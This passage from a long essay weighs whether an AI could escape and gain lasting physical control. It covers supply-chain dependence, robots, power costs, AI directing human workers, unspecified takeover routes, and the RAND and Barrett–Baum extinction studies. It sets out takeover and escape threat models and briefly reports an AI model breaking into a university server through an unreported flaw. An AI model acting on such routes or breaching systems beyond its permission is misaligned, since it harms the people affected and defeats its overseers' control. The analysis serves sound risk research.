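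Cotra has two answers. Chip companies may train AI systems on this unwritten knowledge because it would be profitable. Or an AI might learn well enough to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Both seem plausible, but the first requires people's cooperation and the second takes time, during which the existing chips have to keep working.

Chip factories depend on suppliers of chemicals, gases, metals and very pure quartz. Globaia's *AI Chain* maps 109 stages in the physical supply chain for AI and counts 32 at which a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. Lee points out that someone has to be at the right mine in Chile when a machine there needs help. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people, and Lee does not dispute this. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain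 and track how the number of people it needs changes over time.

### How much robots have changed this

Factories had about five million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. A general-purpose robot, such as a humanoid, would help more than a fixed arm with varied repair jobs. Companies are making many more humanoids than they did in 2025, but counts differ. The research firm Counterpoint counted just over 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, according to *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body said that China alone had shipped more than 40,000 in the same period, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026).

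Few of these robots do work that would keep a computer running. According to Counterpoint figures reported by Yang (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews, more than 60% of the humanoids went to entertainment, research, education and data collection. Manufacturing received 13% and warehouses 5%, together about 4,000 robots in six months.

Cotra suspects that the main problem with humanoid robots is their brains, in which case better AI could make the existing bodies useful quite suddenly. Lee doubts that the bodies are good enough either. Human hands have a great many touch sensors, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. He recalls writing in about 2020 that small delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere. They worked well and needed no breakthrough, but years later they were still uncommon, perhaps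 because repairs and low margins made the business unattractive.

Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest. For an AI trying to operate without people, this would be little better than no automation. A later post in Planned Obsolescence gives the example of farmers with tractors, who produce vastly more than medieval farmers did, but whose harvest would still fall to zero if all the people left. Output per worker can therefore rise a hundredfold without making an AI any more self-sufficient. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point when machines in an industry could first produce anything at all by themselves, which no major industry has reached.

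Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of January 2026 and more likely than not will within ten. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance of it happening within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of it never happening. Some of the gap comes from Cotra's second path, in which a superintelligence develops tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological, instead of using robots. Lee thinks enough smart AIs would probably find some way, but that it could take decades.

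An AI might need much less than the whole supply chain if it grew slowly. One LessWrong commenter thought that if people vanished, the power grid would collapse within days and the AI would shut down. Another imagined a single AI with the abilities of the mathematician John von Neumann, running on one solar-powered chip and operating two robots remotely. Solar panels can last 30 years and chips perhaps as long, so the AI could collect more of both from empty houses and data centres. It could eventually make chips with electron beams, which is slow but needs much simpler machines. Once the first commenter realised that this AI was off the grid, they agreed that it could rebuild, "painfully and slowly".

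This is a good objection to the claim that an AI without industry must quickly die. But it assumes that robots can repair each other with salvaged parts, which nobody has shown as of 2026, and that an AI of von Neumann's ability can fit on one chip. Whether it can fit depends on how much computing such a capable mind needs.

### What a superintelligence would cost to run

One commenter on the long LessWrong compendium of an AI's options, who works on software for AI chips, said that an escaped superintelligence could not afford to exist on stolen computers and stolen money, citing an estimate that brains are about 1,000 times as energy-efficient as computers. The compendium's compiler used the same estimate to argue the opposite. A brain uses about 20 watts, the compiler reasoned, so a human-level AI would use 20 kilowatts. At the German price of €0.33 per kilowatt-hour, that costs a little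 over €6 an hour, less than a human worker.

The programmer replied that a superintelligence would need at least 1,000 times as much computing as a human-level system, which brings it to 20 megawatts. Both calculations have the same form:

$$\text{cost per hour} = 0.02\ \text{kW} \times e \times m \times \text{price per kWh}$$

Here $e$ is how many times as much energy a computer needs as a brain for the same work, and $m$ is how many times as much computing the AI needs as a human-level system. Both commenters set $e$ to 1,000. They disagree only about $m$, which the compiler sets to 1 and the programmer sets to 1,000.

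| Assumptions | Power | Electricity per hour | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e = 1{,}000$, $m = 1$ | 20 kW | €6.60 | €58,000 |
| $e = 1{,}000$, $m = 30$ | 600 kW | €198 | €1.7 million |
| $e = 1{,}000$, $m = 1{,}000$ | 20 MW | €6,600 | €58 million |
| $e = 1$, $m = 1{,}000$ | 20 kW | €6.60 | €58,000 |

The programmer argued that $m$ is large because, on most benchmarks, each small improvement takes a large multiple of the computing power. If each step takes ten times as much computing power as the last, a thousandfold increase gives three steps. But nobody knows how many steps separate a human-level system from a superintelligence, or how steps on a benchmark relate to power over the world. Human brains are some evidence against a huge multiplier, since von Neumann's presumably used about as much energy as anybody else's. However, all human brains are similar, so they are weak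 evidence about far more capable minds.

The value of $e$ is also unlikely to stay at 1,000. A third commenter expected roughly five doublings in the efficiency of chips and five in the efficiency of algorithms over ten years. Ten doublings would multiply efficiency by 1,024, which would reduce the cost of the programmer's superintelligence to that of the compiler's human-level system. The same commenter guessed that GPT-5, with the right software around it, might be able to outsmart humanity. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and this did not happen, so the guess was at least too early.

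Judging by current frontier models, the compiler's figure is not absurd for ordinary work. Twenty kilowatts is roughly what two of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers draw at full load. In August 2025 Google said that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, and at that rate 20 kilowatts would be enough to answer about 23 prompts a second. But *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) emphasises that an agent working full time uses far more energy than a chatbot that mostly waits for its user to type. The calculation also leaves out the cost of hardware. In 2025, renting the 16 chips in those two servers cost about $30 to $50 an hour, several times the price of the electricity.

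The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index let us compare what AI and people cost for the same work. Fable 5's spending cap came to about $6 for each hour the professionals had needed. Less than a sixth of its work was acceptable, so an hour's worth of acceptable work cost up to $38, compared with the roughly $23 an hour the professionals had earned. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) notes that AI is typically far cheaper than people on tasks it already does well, such as transcription and routine translation. These figures don't show what a superintelligence would cost.

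The power needs that the programmer estimates would be a serious problem for an AI in hiding. The fraud that Chapman helped to run brought in over $17 million, which would pay for roughly three months of electricity at €6,600 an hour. No home computer draws 20 kilowatts, and the programmer adds that connections between hacked home computers are too slow for them to run one large model together. However, according to Clark in *Import AI 467*, researchers have built a prototype virus that runs its own small language model on the machines it takes over.

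Twenty megawatts is a modest amount of power for a company that wants to run an AI. Microsoft's Pecos site should add two gigawatts, enough for 100 such systems. An AI that needs this much power therefore has a strong reason to stay in its developer's data centre and make itself useful there. Staying removes the need to hide but makes the AI more dependent on people.

### Employing or governing the people it needs

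An AI that needs people for power, chips and repair can continue to rely on them. If it wants only sustained work and resources, this dependence hardly limits it. For example, an AI that runs a manufacturer's purchasing can rely on the electricity company just as its human colleagues do.

The same reply may also defend the possibility of lasting control, though less easily. Planned Obsolescence calls it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Every human ruler has depended on other people for food and soldiers. When the two LessWrong commenters discussed Stalin, the sceptic pointed out that he had patiently taken over an existing organisation by making and breaking alliances, and had not had to build a civilisation from nothing. The sceptic expects a successful AI takeover to look much the same.

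An AI depends on people more immediately than a dictator does, because it stops running when the power goes off. The few hundred people at a data centre could shut it down in an afternoon. An AI that ran at many sites could survive losing one, unless workers at the others joined in. Millions of workers would struggle to organise a strike against an AI that read their messages, but a small group at one of Globaia's 32 chokepoints might manage it. Binder argues that governments' need for taxpayers and soldiers has helped keep them accountable, and people whom an AI needed would presumably keep some similar influence over it.

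People directed by an AI might also be much more productive. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) imagine an AI giving real-time advice to workers equipped with cameras and microphones. They estimate that, even without better robots, this could double the average worker's output, better-run organisations could triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs could double it again. Together, these gains would multiply output by twelve, which they round to about ten.

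The tenfold figure in *The Industrial Explosion* is uncertain in both directions. The paper infers the gain for workers from the gap between average and excellent ones, using a normal distribution. A comment on the forum version passes on David Manheim's objection that the very best workers may be many times better than average, which would make the figure too low. But well-run firms may be productive partly because they employ good workers, so multiplying the two gains probably counts some of the advantage twice. The estimate also assumes that people do as the AI advises, which the clerk at Andon Market sometimes doesn't do.

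Lee expects that an AI could run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything. He thinks this would take tens of millions of people, and hopes they would not tolerate it.

### Automation for profit

People may also end this dependence themselves. Cotra expects AI companies, chip factories and equipment makers to race to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, because automation will be faster and cheaper. An AI would then become self-sufficient without having to plan for it. One LessWrong commenter thought that persuading people to allow robot mines and factories would be easier and quicker for an AI than inventing nanotechnology.

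Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could multiply once AI could control them as well as people control their bodies. In one method, they compare what American factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and machines. Output is about half that value, so factories that only made more factories would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect better management by AI to shorten this to a year or less.

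Their other method starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average pace would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, and would pay for itself in five months. Building new factories in a hurry would stretch this to one to two years, and cheap AI labour in design and management might bring it back to about one. The number of robots last doubled over six years. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and at one point they say "a few years" instead of one.

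Binder reaches a similar answer using government tables of what 402 American industries buy from each other. If machines did all the labour and the economy reinvested everything it could, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Today's economy can't grow this fast because there would be nobody to staff the extra factories. The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it seems, since both use data on existing American production and assume AI that can do every job.

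Starting from the economy of 2026 would take longer. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. So even on these assumptions, an AI would depend on people for years after it could do all the thinking that people do.

Binder considers Lee's objection about the last few percent of tasks weak. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This answers an objection about growth, but an AI would still not be self-sufficient, because production would stop without those workers.

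A critic of Davidson and Hadshar wrote that a new mine normally takes over a decade to get from exploration to a feasibility study, then nearly two years for planning and permits, and 2.6 years for construction. One reply was that an industry could still double every year if mines took three years to open, by opening eight times as many mines in each three-year round as in the last. That works if companies already know where to dig. Binder adds that mining is only about 1% of output, so the economy could bear much higher mining costs, but paying more does not always make a mine open sooner.

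Energy sets another limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 a day. The panel needs ten days to produce the energy used to build it, so an economy powered by such panels could not double much faster than once a week, even if nothing else limited its growth. Epoch AI knows of only one public attempt to work out how quickly a specific technology could grow with AI labour, Binder's work on solar power (*The missing half of AI futurism debates*, 2026). Binder's design could double in weeks. Epoch AI complains that people have thought hard about how good AI might become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies would be to build.

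Binder argues that people would find it very hard to stop such growth, since any state or country that refused the robots would fall behind one that accepted them. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder commented that Binder's analysis showed an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little evidence of how likely it was. That seems right. Competition gives companies and governments a strong reason to automate the most valuable work, but automating some links in the supply chain may not earn much even if the robots work well, as with Lee's delivery robots.

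If people automate the whole chain that supplies power, chips and repair, an AI could gain lasting control and might no longer need people at all. This would happen slowly, and mostly with AIs that people trust enough to put in charge. It would help an escaped AI little, because that AI would have to hide until the robots were ready and then take them from whoever controlled them. But an AI already running the factories would not need to take anything, and people might lose control gradually without any attack.

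### An AI that does not need to last

The need for upkeep deters only an AI that cares about continuing to run. An AI that wanted to destroy something, or that followed the orders of a person who did, could act without planning for its own upkeep. It also would not have to damage its own power supply straight away, and existing equipment would keep working for a while. Dependence on people therefore does not rule out catastrophic damage, but it is still an obstacle to lasting control, which requires the AI or a successor to keep running.

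It also covers an AI that wants to survive but misjudges its position. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs throughout the chain, and nobody is sure whether those people are replaceable. An AI that wrongly decided it could manage without them might kill them, then fail months later when something broke that only they knew how to fix.

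## How much weight to give routes nobody can specify

People who expect an AI to gain physical power point to hired helpers, hacked machines and automated laboratories, and they also expect it to find routes that nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky's lower-bound argument covers only described routes, so the unknown ones need a separate argument, and nobody can check a route without knowing what it is.

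### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

The usual reason for giving weight to routes nobody can specify comes from chess. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he could not predict the moves former world champion Garry Kasparov would make against a weaker player, but could confidently predict that Kasparov would win. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly tells readers not to fixate on the details of his takeover scenario, which are only illustrations, because a superintelligence would probably think of a better plan than any human could.

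So it can be reasonable to expect a plan to work without knowing the plan. Chess players even have a formula for this. The Elo system gives each player a rating $R$ that depends on past results, and player A's expected score against player B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player rated 400 points higher should score about 91%, and one rated 800 points higher about 99%. The formula contains nothing about openings or tactics.

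Chess ratings predict results well because they summarise many earlier games, and the next game will be like them. The players start with equal pieces, know all the rules and can see the whole board. Nobody can rate a superintelligence's ability to take over a civilisation, because there have been no earlier contests of that kind. An escaped AI would also start with hardly any resources, far fewer than its opponents. Most of the relevant facts would be hidden from it, and its opponents could change the rules along the way, as a bank does when it starts asking for another document.

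Chess also gives some idea of how much a bad start matters, because a strong player can begin with a piece missing. In 2020 the program Komodo, which was far stronger than any human at ordinary chess, played a match against the grandmaster David Smerdon without one of its knights and lost 5–1. Versions of another program, Leela, trained specially for such games, have since done much better, beating strong players even without a queen. Skill can therefore make up for a surprisingly bad start, but only up to a point. A player with only a king can't win, because a lone king cannot give checkmate.

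The comparison is most convincing where AIs already have a record of success. Claude Mythos Preview broke into a university's server through a flaw that nobody had pointed out to it, and an agent that does this often will probably get into the next server too, in a way nobody can name beforehand. The comparison is also fairly convincing for an AI running a large company against competitors. It is least convincing for an escaped AI that wants a workshop or a country, since no AI has a record of winning from that position.

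### Why a convincing route may never appear in public

Critics often ask why, if there are so many routes, nobody has published a convincing one. Nielsen heard an AI investor complain that "doomers" never describe in convincing detail how things will go wrong. Nielsen sympathises, but gives three reasons, which he calls persuasion paradoxes, why such a description may never appear.

A detailed, convincing route to extinction would also be a set of instructions. A recipe for a cheap antimatter bomb that anyone could check would be better evidence of danger than the remark that a superintelligence might find one. But nobody should publish such a recipe, so Nielsen thinks people should be glad that the arguments are vague.

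People tend to prevent a disaster when someone argues convincingly enough that it will happen. If somebody had convincingly shown around 1940 that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them.

Finally, people cannot describe in detail a route that takes superhuman intelligence to find. Novelists have a similar problem writing characters much cleverer than themselves. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge called this barrier "an opaque wall across the future". Nielsen does not think the wall is entirely opaque, because even a superintelligence would have to obey the laws of physics.

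These reasons apply to some routes much better than to others. Danger is a good reason to say little about how to make a pathogen. But many of the steps that sceptics doubt can be described safely, such as finding someone to sign the lease on a machine shop, keeping a bank account open or getting an honest report from a hired inspector, so danger doesn't justify being vague about them. Nielsen's last reason also doesn't support Karnofsky's argument, in which AIs with roughly human abilities win by numbers, because people ought to be able to describe what several hundred million remote workers would do.

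The effect on a person's overall estimate is easy to work out. Let $p$ be the probability that a good route exists, and let $m$ be the chance that nobody would have published it even so. If no good route exists, then certainly nobody has published one. After finding no convincing route in public, the probability that one exists is

$$P(\text{route exists} \mid \text{none published}) = \frac{pm}{pm + 1 - p}$$

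To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that $p$ is 40%. If people usually publish such routes, so that $m$ is only 30%, the silence lowers the estimate to 17%. If Nielsen's reasons raise $m$ to 90%, the silence lowers it only to 37.5%. No value of $m$ raises the estimate above the original 40%. The paradoxes can explain why no route is public, but they give no reason to believe in a secret one. Nielsen makes much the same point when he says that the paradoxes hold whether the worry about superintelligence is sound or "total baloney".

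### Whether there is anything left to find

Nielsen has a different reason for taking undiscovered dangers seriously. He imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare could follow a simple recipe to build a device that destroys the world. The answer depends on physics and today's technology, not on AI. Whether an AI could find the recipe matters only if the answer is yes.

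People's intuitions about the oracle's answer vary widely. Nielsen reports that quite a few imaginative scientists think such recipes are plausible, because they know how often matter has done things that once would have sounded absurd. Somebody who had never seen fire would find it hard to believe in a thing that feeds itself, moves very fast and can destroy an area the size of a country. A common reply is that any arrangement of molecules able to wreck the planet would already have formed by chance. Nielsen finds this only partly reassuring, since a designer could make arrangements too complicated to form by chance.

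Past surprises are real evidence that more will come. That evidence bears mostly on catastrophic damage, though, because knowing how to destroy the world would not help an AI control it. Many discoveries also gave nobody power until people built the equipment to use them, as the Manhattan Project did for nuclear fission.

Surprises can favour the defenders too. Nielsen grew up expecting disaster from overpopulation, the ozone hole and much else, and later noticed that people had largely dealt with several of these problems in ways that few had foreseen. He warns that it is easy to confuse "my friends and I don't know a solution" with "there is no solution". Anyone who allows for undescribed routes should therefore also allow for undescribed obstacles and defences. Likewise, sceptics who expect an AI to meet unforeseen difficulties should accept that it may also find unforeseen openings.

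### Claims that no result could refute

An appeal to unknown routes can easily become unfalsifiable, so that no possible observation would count against it. If a critic shows that one route fails, the believer can reply that the AI would use another. If nothing happens for twenty years, the believer can say that the AI was waiting or was not yet clever enough. Yudkowsky's prediction that Kasparov would win doesn't have this fault, because a loss would count against it.

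Sceptics can protect their view in the same way. Whenever an AI without a body achieves something physical, it will have used somebody's hands or machines, so sceptics can always say that people helped it and that the achievement doesn't count.

People who believe in unspecified routes could make their claim testable by predicting what should happen well before a takeover. If more capable models find routes that people overlook, each generation should succeed more often by methods the organisers had not listed, in trials with a fixed budget and a physical goal. Anthropic's October report shows that this already happens on computers. In the shops that AI agents run, the surprises have mostly been blunders, such as Luna's attempt to hire somebody in Afghanistan. If this is still true after several more generations, while the models keep getting better at breaking into computers in unexpected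 ways, people should become more doubtful about unknown physical routes.

A long list of possible routes is poor evidence that an AI without a body could gain power over the physical world. Evidence supports a claim only to the extent that we would expect it more if the claim were true than if it were false, and an author with a free week could probably list fifty routes in either case. One good route with evidence for its hardest step supports the claim more than another thirty sketches would.

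Lists can be more informative when several people write them separately, because the overlap gives a rough idea of how much everybody has missed. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. If two lists contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ routes, with $m$ routes on both, the estimated total is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

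If two people list 20 and 15 routes, with 12 in common, the estimated total is about 25, of which they have found 23. If only 3 are in common, the estimate is 100, and they have found 32. The estimate is probably too low when both people have read the same books, because they will tend to think of the same routes. It also leaves out routes that no human would think of, and it counts bad routes along with good ones.

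### Weak routes and weak arguments

Weak routes add up differently from weak arguments. A weak route is a way for the AI to reach its goal that will probably fail, but the AI needs only one route that works. A weak argument is a reason to believe something that leaves a lot of doubt, and that doubt remains even if the argument is sound. Many weak considerations can still make a strong case, as people who defend long lists often say.

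The ten independent routes at 5% each came to a 40% chance of success, whereas arguments combine by changing the odds on a claim. If $L_i$ is how many times likelier the $i$-th piece of evidence is when the claim is true than when it is false, given the evidence before it, then

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times L_1 \times L_2 \times \cdots \times L_n$$

Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 1% and ten independent arguments each double its odds. Its probability rises to 91%. If all ten arguments repeat a single piece of evidence, the odds double only once and the probability rises to 2%. Weak arguments can therefore have a larger combined effect than weak routes, but that effect also shrinks more if the arguments depend on each other.

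Philosophers of religion have argued for decades about whether several failed proofs of God's existence can together amount to evidence. In 1966 Antony Flew said they cannot. He compared the proofs to leaky buckets and argued that having ten of them is no better than having one. Swinburne replies in *The Existence of God* (2004) that leaky buckets will hold water if you jam them together so that the holes in one press against the solid parts of the next.

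Swinburne gives some plainer examples. "All students have long hair" and "Smith is a student" together prove that Smith has long hair, though neither does alone. Smith had blood on his hands, gained from Mrs Jones's death and was nearby at the time. Together these facts may make it probable that he murdered her, even though no single one does. Golding notes in a review, *The Existence of God, 2d ed*, that Swinburne concedes no single argument makes God's existence more likely than not, so his case depends on combining them.

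Swinburne is right that leaky buckets can hold water if they are stacked so that their holes don't line up, but applying this to weak routes requires showing where each route fails. An AI that can earn money but cannot sign anything and a helper who can sign but has no money make up for each other's limits quite well. Two ways of hiring strangers from the same bank account do not, because both fail if the bank freezes the account.

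Law argues in *A 'cumulative case' for the existence of God?* that some supposedly cumulative cases are really ladders, in which the conclusion depends on every step. He imagines a prosecutor who proves that somebody killed Johnson, then that the killer was human, had two legs, spoke English and wore clothes. Finally, the prosecutor offers a shaky argument that the killer was McLatchie, the defendant. Nearly every step is solid, yet there is almost no case against McLatchie. In a real cumulative case, the prosecution could lose one piece of evidence and still have enough to convict.

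Many lists of an AI's options are structured like the case against McLatchie. Most of the evidence is about errands and everyday work, and adding more of it does little to support the last step, which is gaining lasting control.

A mathematician started a long debate on LessWrong by announcing a switch from relying on one relatively strong argument to relying on many independent weak ones. The mathematician had used the old method on every question, including whether donors should support work on AI risk, and had kept changing sides as new evidence arrived. People who already relied on many weak arguments seemed to hold steadier views, which later evidence more often confirmed.

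The mathematician's main example was the claim that studying a quantitative subject raises a person's earnings. Six arguments supported it, and each had a reasonable counterargument. If each counterargument had an independent 50% chance of defeating its argument, all six counterarguments would succeed less than 2% of the time. Because the arguments were not fully independent, the mathematician settled on about 90% confidence in the claim.

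This calculation treats arguments as if they were routes. It gives the chance that at least one argument survives, but a weak argument that survives its counterargument is still weak. The conclusion about earnings may well be right, but the calculation doesn't establish it. The same arithmetic would be correct for an AI with six independent routes, each with an even chance of working.

The main objection in the debate was that weak arguments may not be independent of one another, and the mathematician agreed that this was the most serious objection. Suppose an investor likes a start-up because its sector is growing, colleagues recommend the sector, the project looks good and impressive people are joining the field. A financial bubble could cause all four. Another reader pointed out that someone surrounded by one political side will hear many weak arguments for that side, and that people can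 easily think of weak arguments for whatever they want to believe.

In reply, the mathematician recommended using both methods and collecting weak arguments from opponents as well. He said four to eight arguments were often enough. Another suggestion was to ask what the world would look like if the claim were true, write down several separate predictions, and only then check them. This seems the most useful proposal, because it stops the author from picking only the evidence that fits.

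Separate arguments that an AI would be a brilliant hacker, manipulator, investor and engineer may support each other less than a reader thinks. If they all assume that a future AI will be far better than people at everything, they are one argument, and it is only as good as the evidence for that assumption.

### How people misjudge lists

Even someone who understands the arithmetic may misjudge a list of unlikely routes. In an experiment the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973, people chose between bets on drawing a red marble from a bag. One bet gave them a single draw from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another gave them seven draws from a bag in which a tenth were red, with the marble put back each time, and they won if they drew red at least once. Most people preferred the single draw, which wins 50% of the time, although the seven draws win 52% of the time.

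People also overrated a bet that needed a run of successes. Most preferred a 48% chance of drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was nine-tenths red to the single draw at 50%. A common explanation is that people start from the chance of one draw and adjust it too little. The gaps were only about two percentage points, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the error than of its size. It suggests that people underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely routes will work.

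In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found an error in the other direction. They asked people to estimate the chance that a death in the United States had various causes. One group put the chance of a natural cause at 58%. Another group judged the parts separately and gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and other natural causes 33%, which adds up to 73%. People gave the same deaths more weight once the parts were named. An author who splits "hiring people" into ten entries may raise a reader's total in the same way, without adding a new route.

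*The paradox of argument strength* (Obermaier and Koch, 2024) reports four experiments on how people rate a proposal when weaker arguments appear alongside a strong one. The analyses included 566 people, who read a text supporting a proposal such as a new railway line. Some saw only a strong argument, such as that the journey would be half an hour shorter. Others also saw weaker ones, such as that the line would have fewer curves. All then rated the proposal from 1 to 5.

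| Proposal | Strong argument alone | With clearly weak arguments added | With moderate arguments added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural centre | 3.88 | – | 4.22 |
| New railway line | 3.75 | 3.47 | – |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 | – |
| Health check for young adults | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

Moderate arguments made people more favourable to a proposal, and clearly weak ones made them less favourable. The arguments about the cultural centre were meant to be weak, but participants rated them as moderate, and Obermaier and Koch used the later experiments to test whether this explained the difference. Many participants in the last two experiments were students, and all four experiments measured how much people liked a proposal, not how probable they thought something was. Still, the results suggest that adding many weak routes to one good route could make an author's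 case less persuasive.

This reaction may be partly sensible. One LessWrong commenter finds a strong-sounding argument less convincing when weak ones come with it, because someone who can't recognise a bad argument may have missed a flaw in the good one. That is a fair reason to trust an author less, but it doesn't affect whether a laboratory would ship what an AI ordered, which a reader can check separately.

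How the question is posed can push a reader's estimate too high or too low. A reader who makes a single guess about whether any of thirty routes would work will probably guess too low. Giving each route its own probability and adding them up will probably produce too high a total, even before accounting for obstacles the routes share. A few absurd entries in a list may also lead a reader to dismiss the good ones. Neither side can therefore settle the matter by accusing the other of a well-known bias.

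People tend to give too little weight to routes that are not on the list. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people fault trees listing reasons a car might not start. When the researchers left out several major branches, people should have moved all the probability of those branches to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. This supports the believers' complaint that sceptics overlook routes nobody has listed. But the missing branches were faults that mechanics knew about, whereas nobody knows whether an AI has any unlisted routes.

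### Tests for a list of routes

A reader who comes across a list of ways an AI might gain physical power can put it through several tests.

1. Write the level of influence beside each entry, and cross out entries that are only channels or steps. Forty ways to earn money online may include no complete route to anything.
2. Sort what remains by the thing most likely to make it fail, and count the groups instead of the routes.
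3. Pick the least certain step in each route and look for evidence about that step alone. Evidence for the easy steps is usually plentiful and changes little.
4. Where an entry is vague, ask whether more detail would help anyone do harm. If it wouldn't, the author ought to be able to supply it.
5. Spend as long listing obstacles and defences as the author seems to have spent on routes. If both lists grow at the same rate, their lengths cancel out.
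6. Decide what result in the next year or two would lower your estimate, and what would raise it, before looking at any news.
7. Estimate the total twice, once in a single guess and once route by route, allowing for shared obstacles. If the answers are far apart, find out which entries or which obstacle account for the gap.
8. Give undescribed routes a number of their own. If they make up most of the total, the list is hardly contributing, and the estimate depends on how capable the AI is and on how often such systems have found unexpected ways to do physical things.

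## Studies that weigh several routes together

A few researchers have assessed several routes at once, or the barriers that would have to stop all of them. Their conclusions range from a disaster being "very hard" to cause to its having a good chance of happening, partly because they consider different kinds of disaster.

### RAND's three extinction scenarios

In May 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They tried to refute it by working out how an AI might use nuclear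 weapons, diseases or the climate to kill everyone. They did not ask whether an AI would try. They counted only complete extinction, so a disaster that left a few thousand people able to rebuild did not qualify.

Nuclear weapons failed this test because some people would probably survive even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all farmland.

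The team found diseases harder to dismiss. One that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but the team thought a combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length, says the team could neither determine whether this was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

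Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, since people could move towards the poles. But a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. RAND called this "a true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of its hypothesis, although it was unclear how an AI would cause it.

Vermeer writes that an AI would need four things to succeed:

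- the aim of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people

RAND concluded that an AI without all four would fail, but that somebody could plausibly build one that had them, perhaps by accident.

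The three scenarios share some of these obstacles more than others. If they shared all of them fully, adding a fourth or fifth scenario would hardly raise the danger. But "control over physical systems" covers several different problems. An AI that can break into a chemical plant's network is not much closer to launching a missile, so failure at one is weak evidence of failure at the other. Persuasion and secrecy come closest to a shared obstacle, because people who watch for suspicious requests could interrupt any of the three plans. Their difficulty still varies, since hiding an industry that makes hundreds of millions of tonnes of gas is much harder than hiding work in a laboratory.

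Having to run without people is an obstacle mainly in the disease scenario, where the AI has to hunt down survivors after the power stations have lost their staff. It is less clear why the climate scenario requires this, since the gases last for hundreds or thousands of years and an AI that had released enough of them could stop running. According to The Sociable, RAND's separate list of minimum requirements for the climate scenario does not include survival without maintainers.

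RAND also judged the scenarios mostly one at a time, but acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine them. For example, a disease would not have to kill more than 99% of people if the attacker also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. Nuclear weapons could therefore contribute to extinction even though RAND found no plausible way for them to cause it alone.

The study gives no probability, and Vermeer doubts that such numbers are much use to policymakers. The study also offers little reassurance about lower levels of harm. A nuclear war that spared some people would still be catastrophic, and an AI that wanted lasting control might prefer to keep alive the workers who maintain its power supply.

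### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, start from the disaster and work backwards through a fault tree. They consider an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to cause a catastrophe. The top of the tree consists of AND gates, which join six conditions in two groups:

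- **The AI gains the advantage.** Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence, people build an AI that can start the process, and containment fails.
- **The AI uses it to cause a catastrophe.** People fail to make its goals safe, the AI does not make them safe itself, and nothing deters it.

Most of the gates further down are OR gates. People could build the first self-improving AI from a new design or by copying a human brain, and each has its own branches. Attempts to make the goals safe can fail because nobody tries, because the theory is wrong, because the programmers make a mistake or because an adversary interferes. Many parts of the tree also have a branch marked "other" for possibilities nobody has named.

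The argument therefore requires six things to all go wrong, but the diagram shows dozens of ways they could do so, most of them alternatives to one another. Sceptics and believers can use the same diagram, with sceptics emphasising the six requirements and believers the many ways of meeting them.

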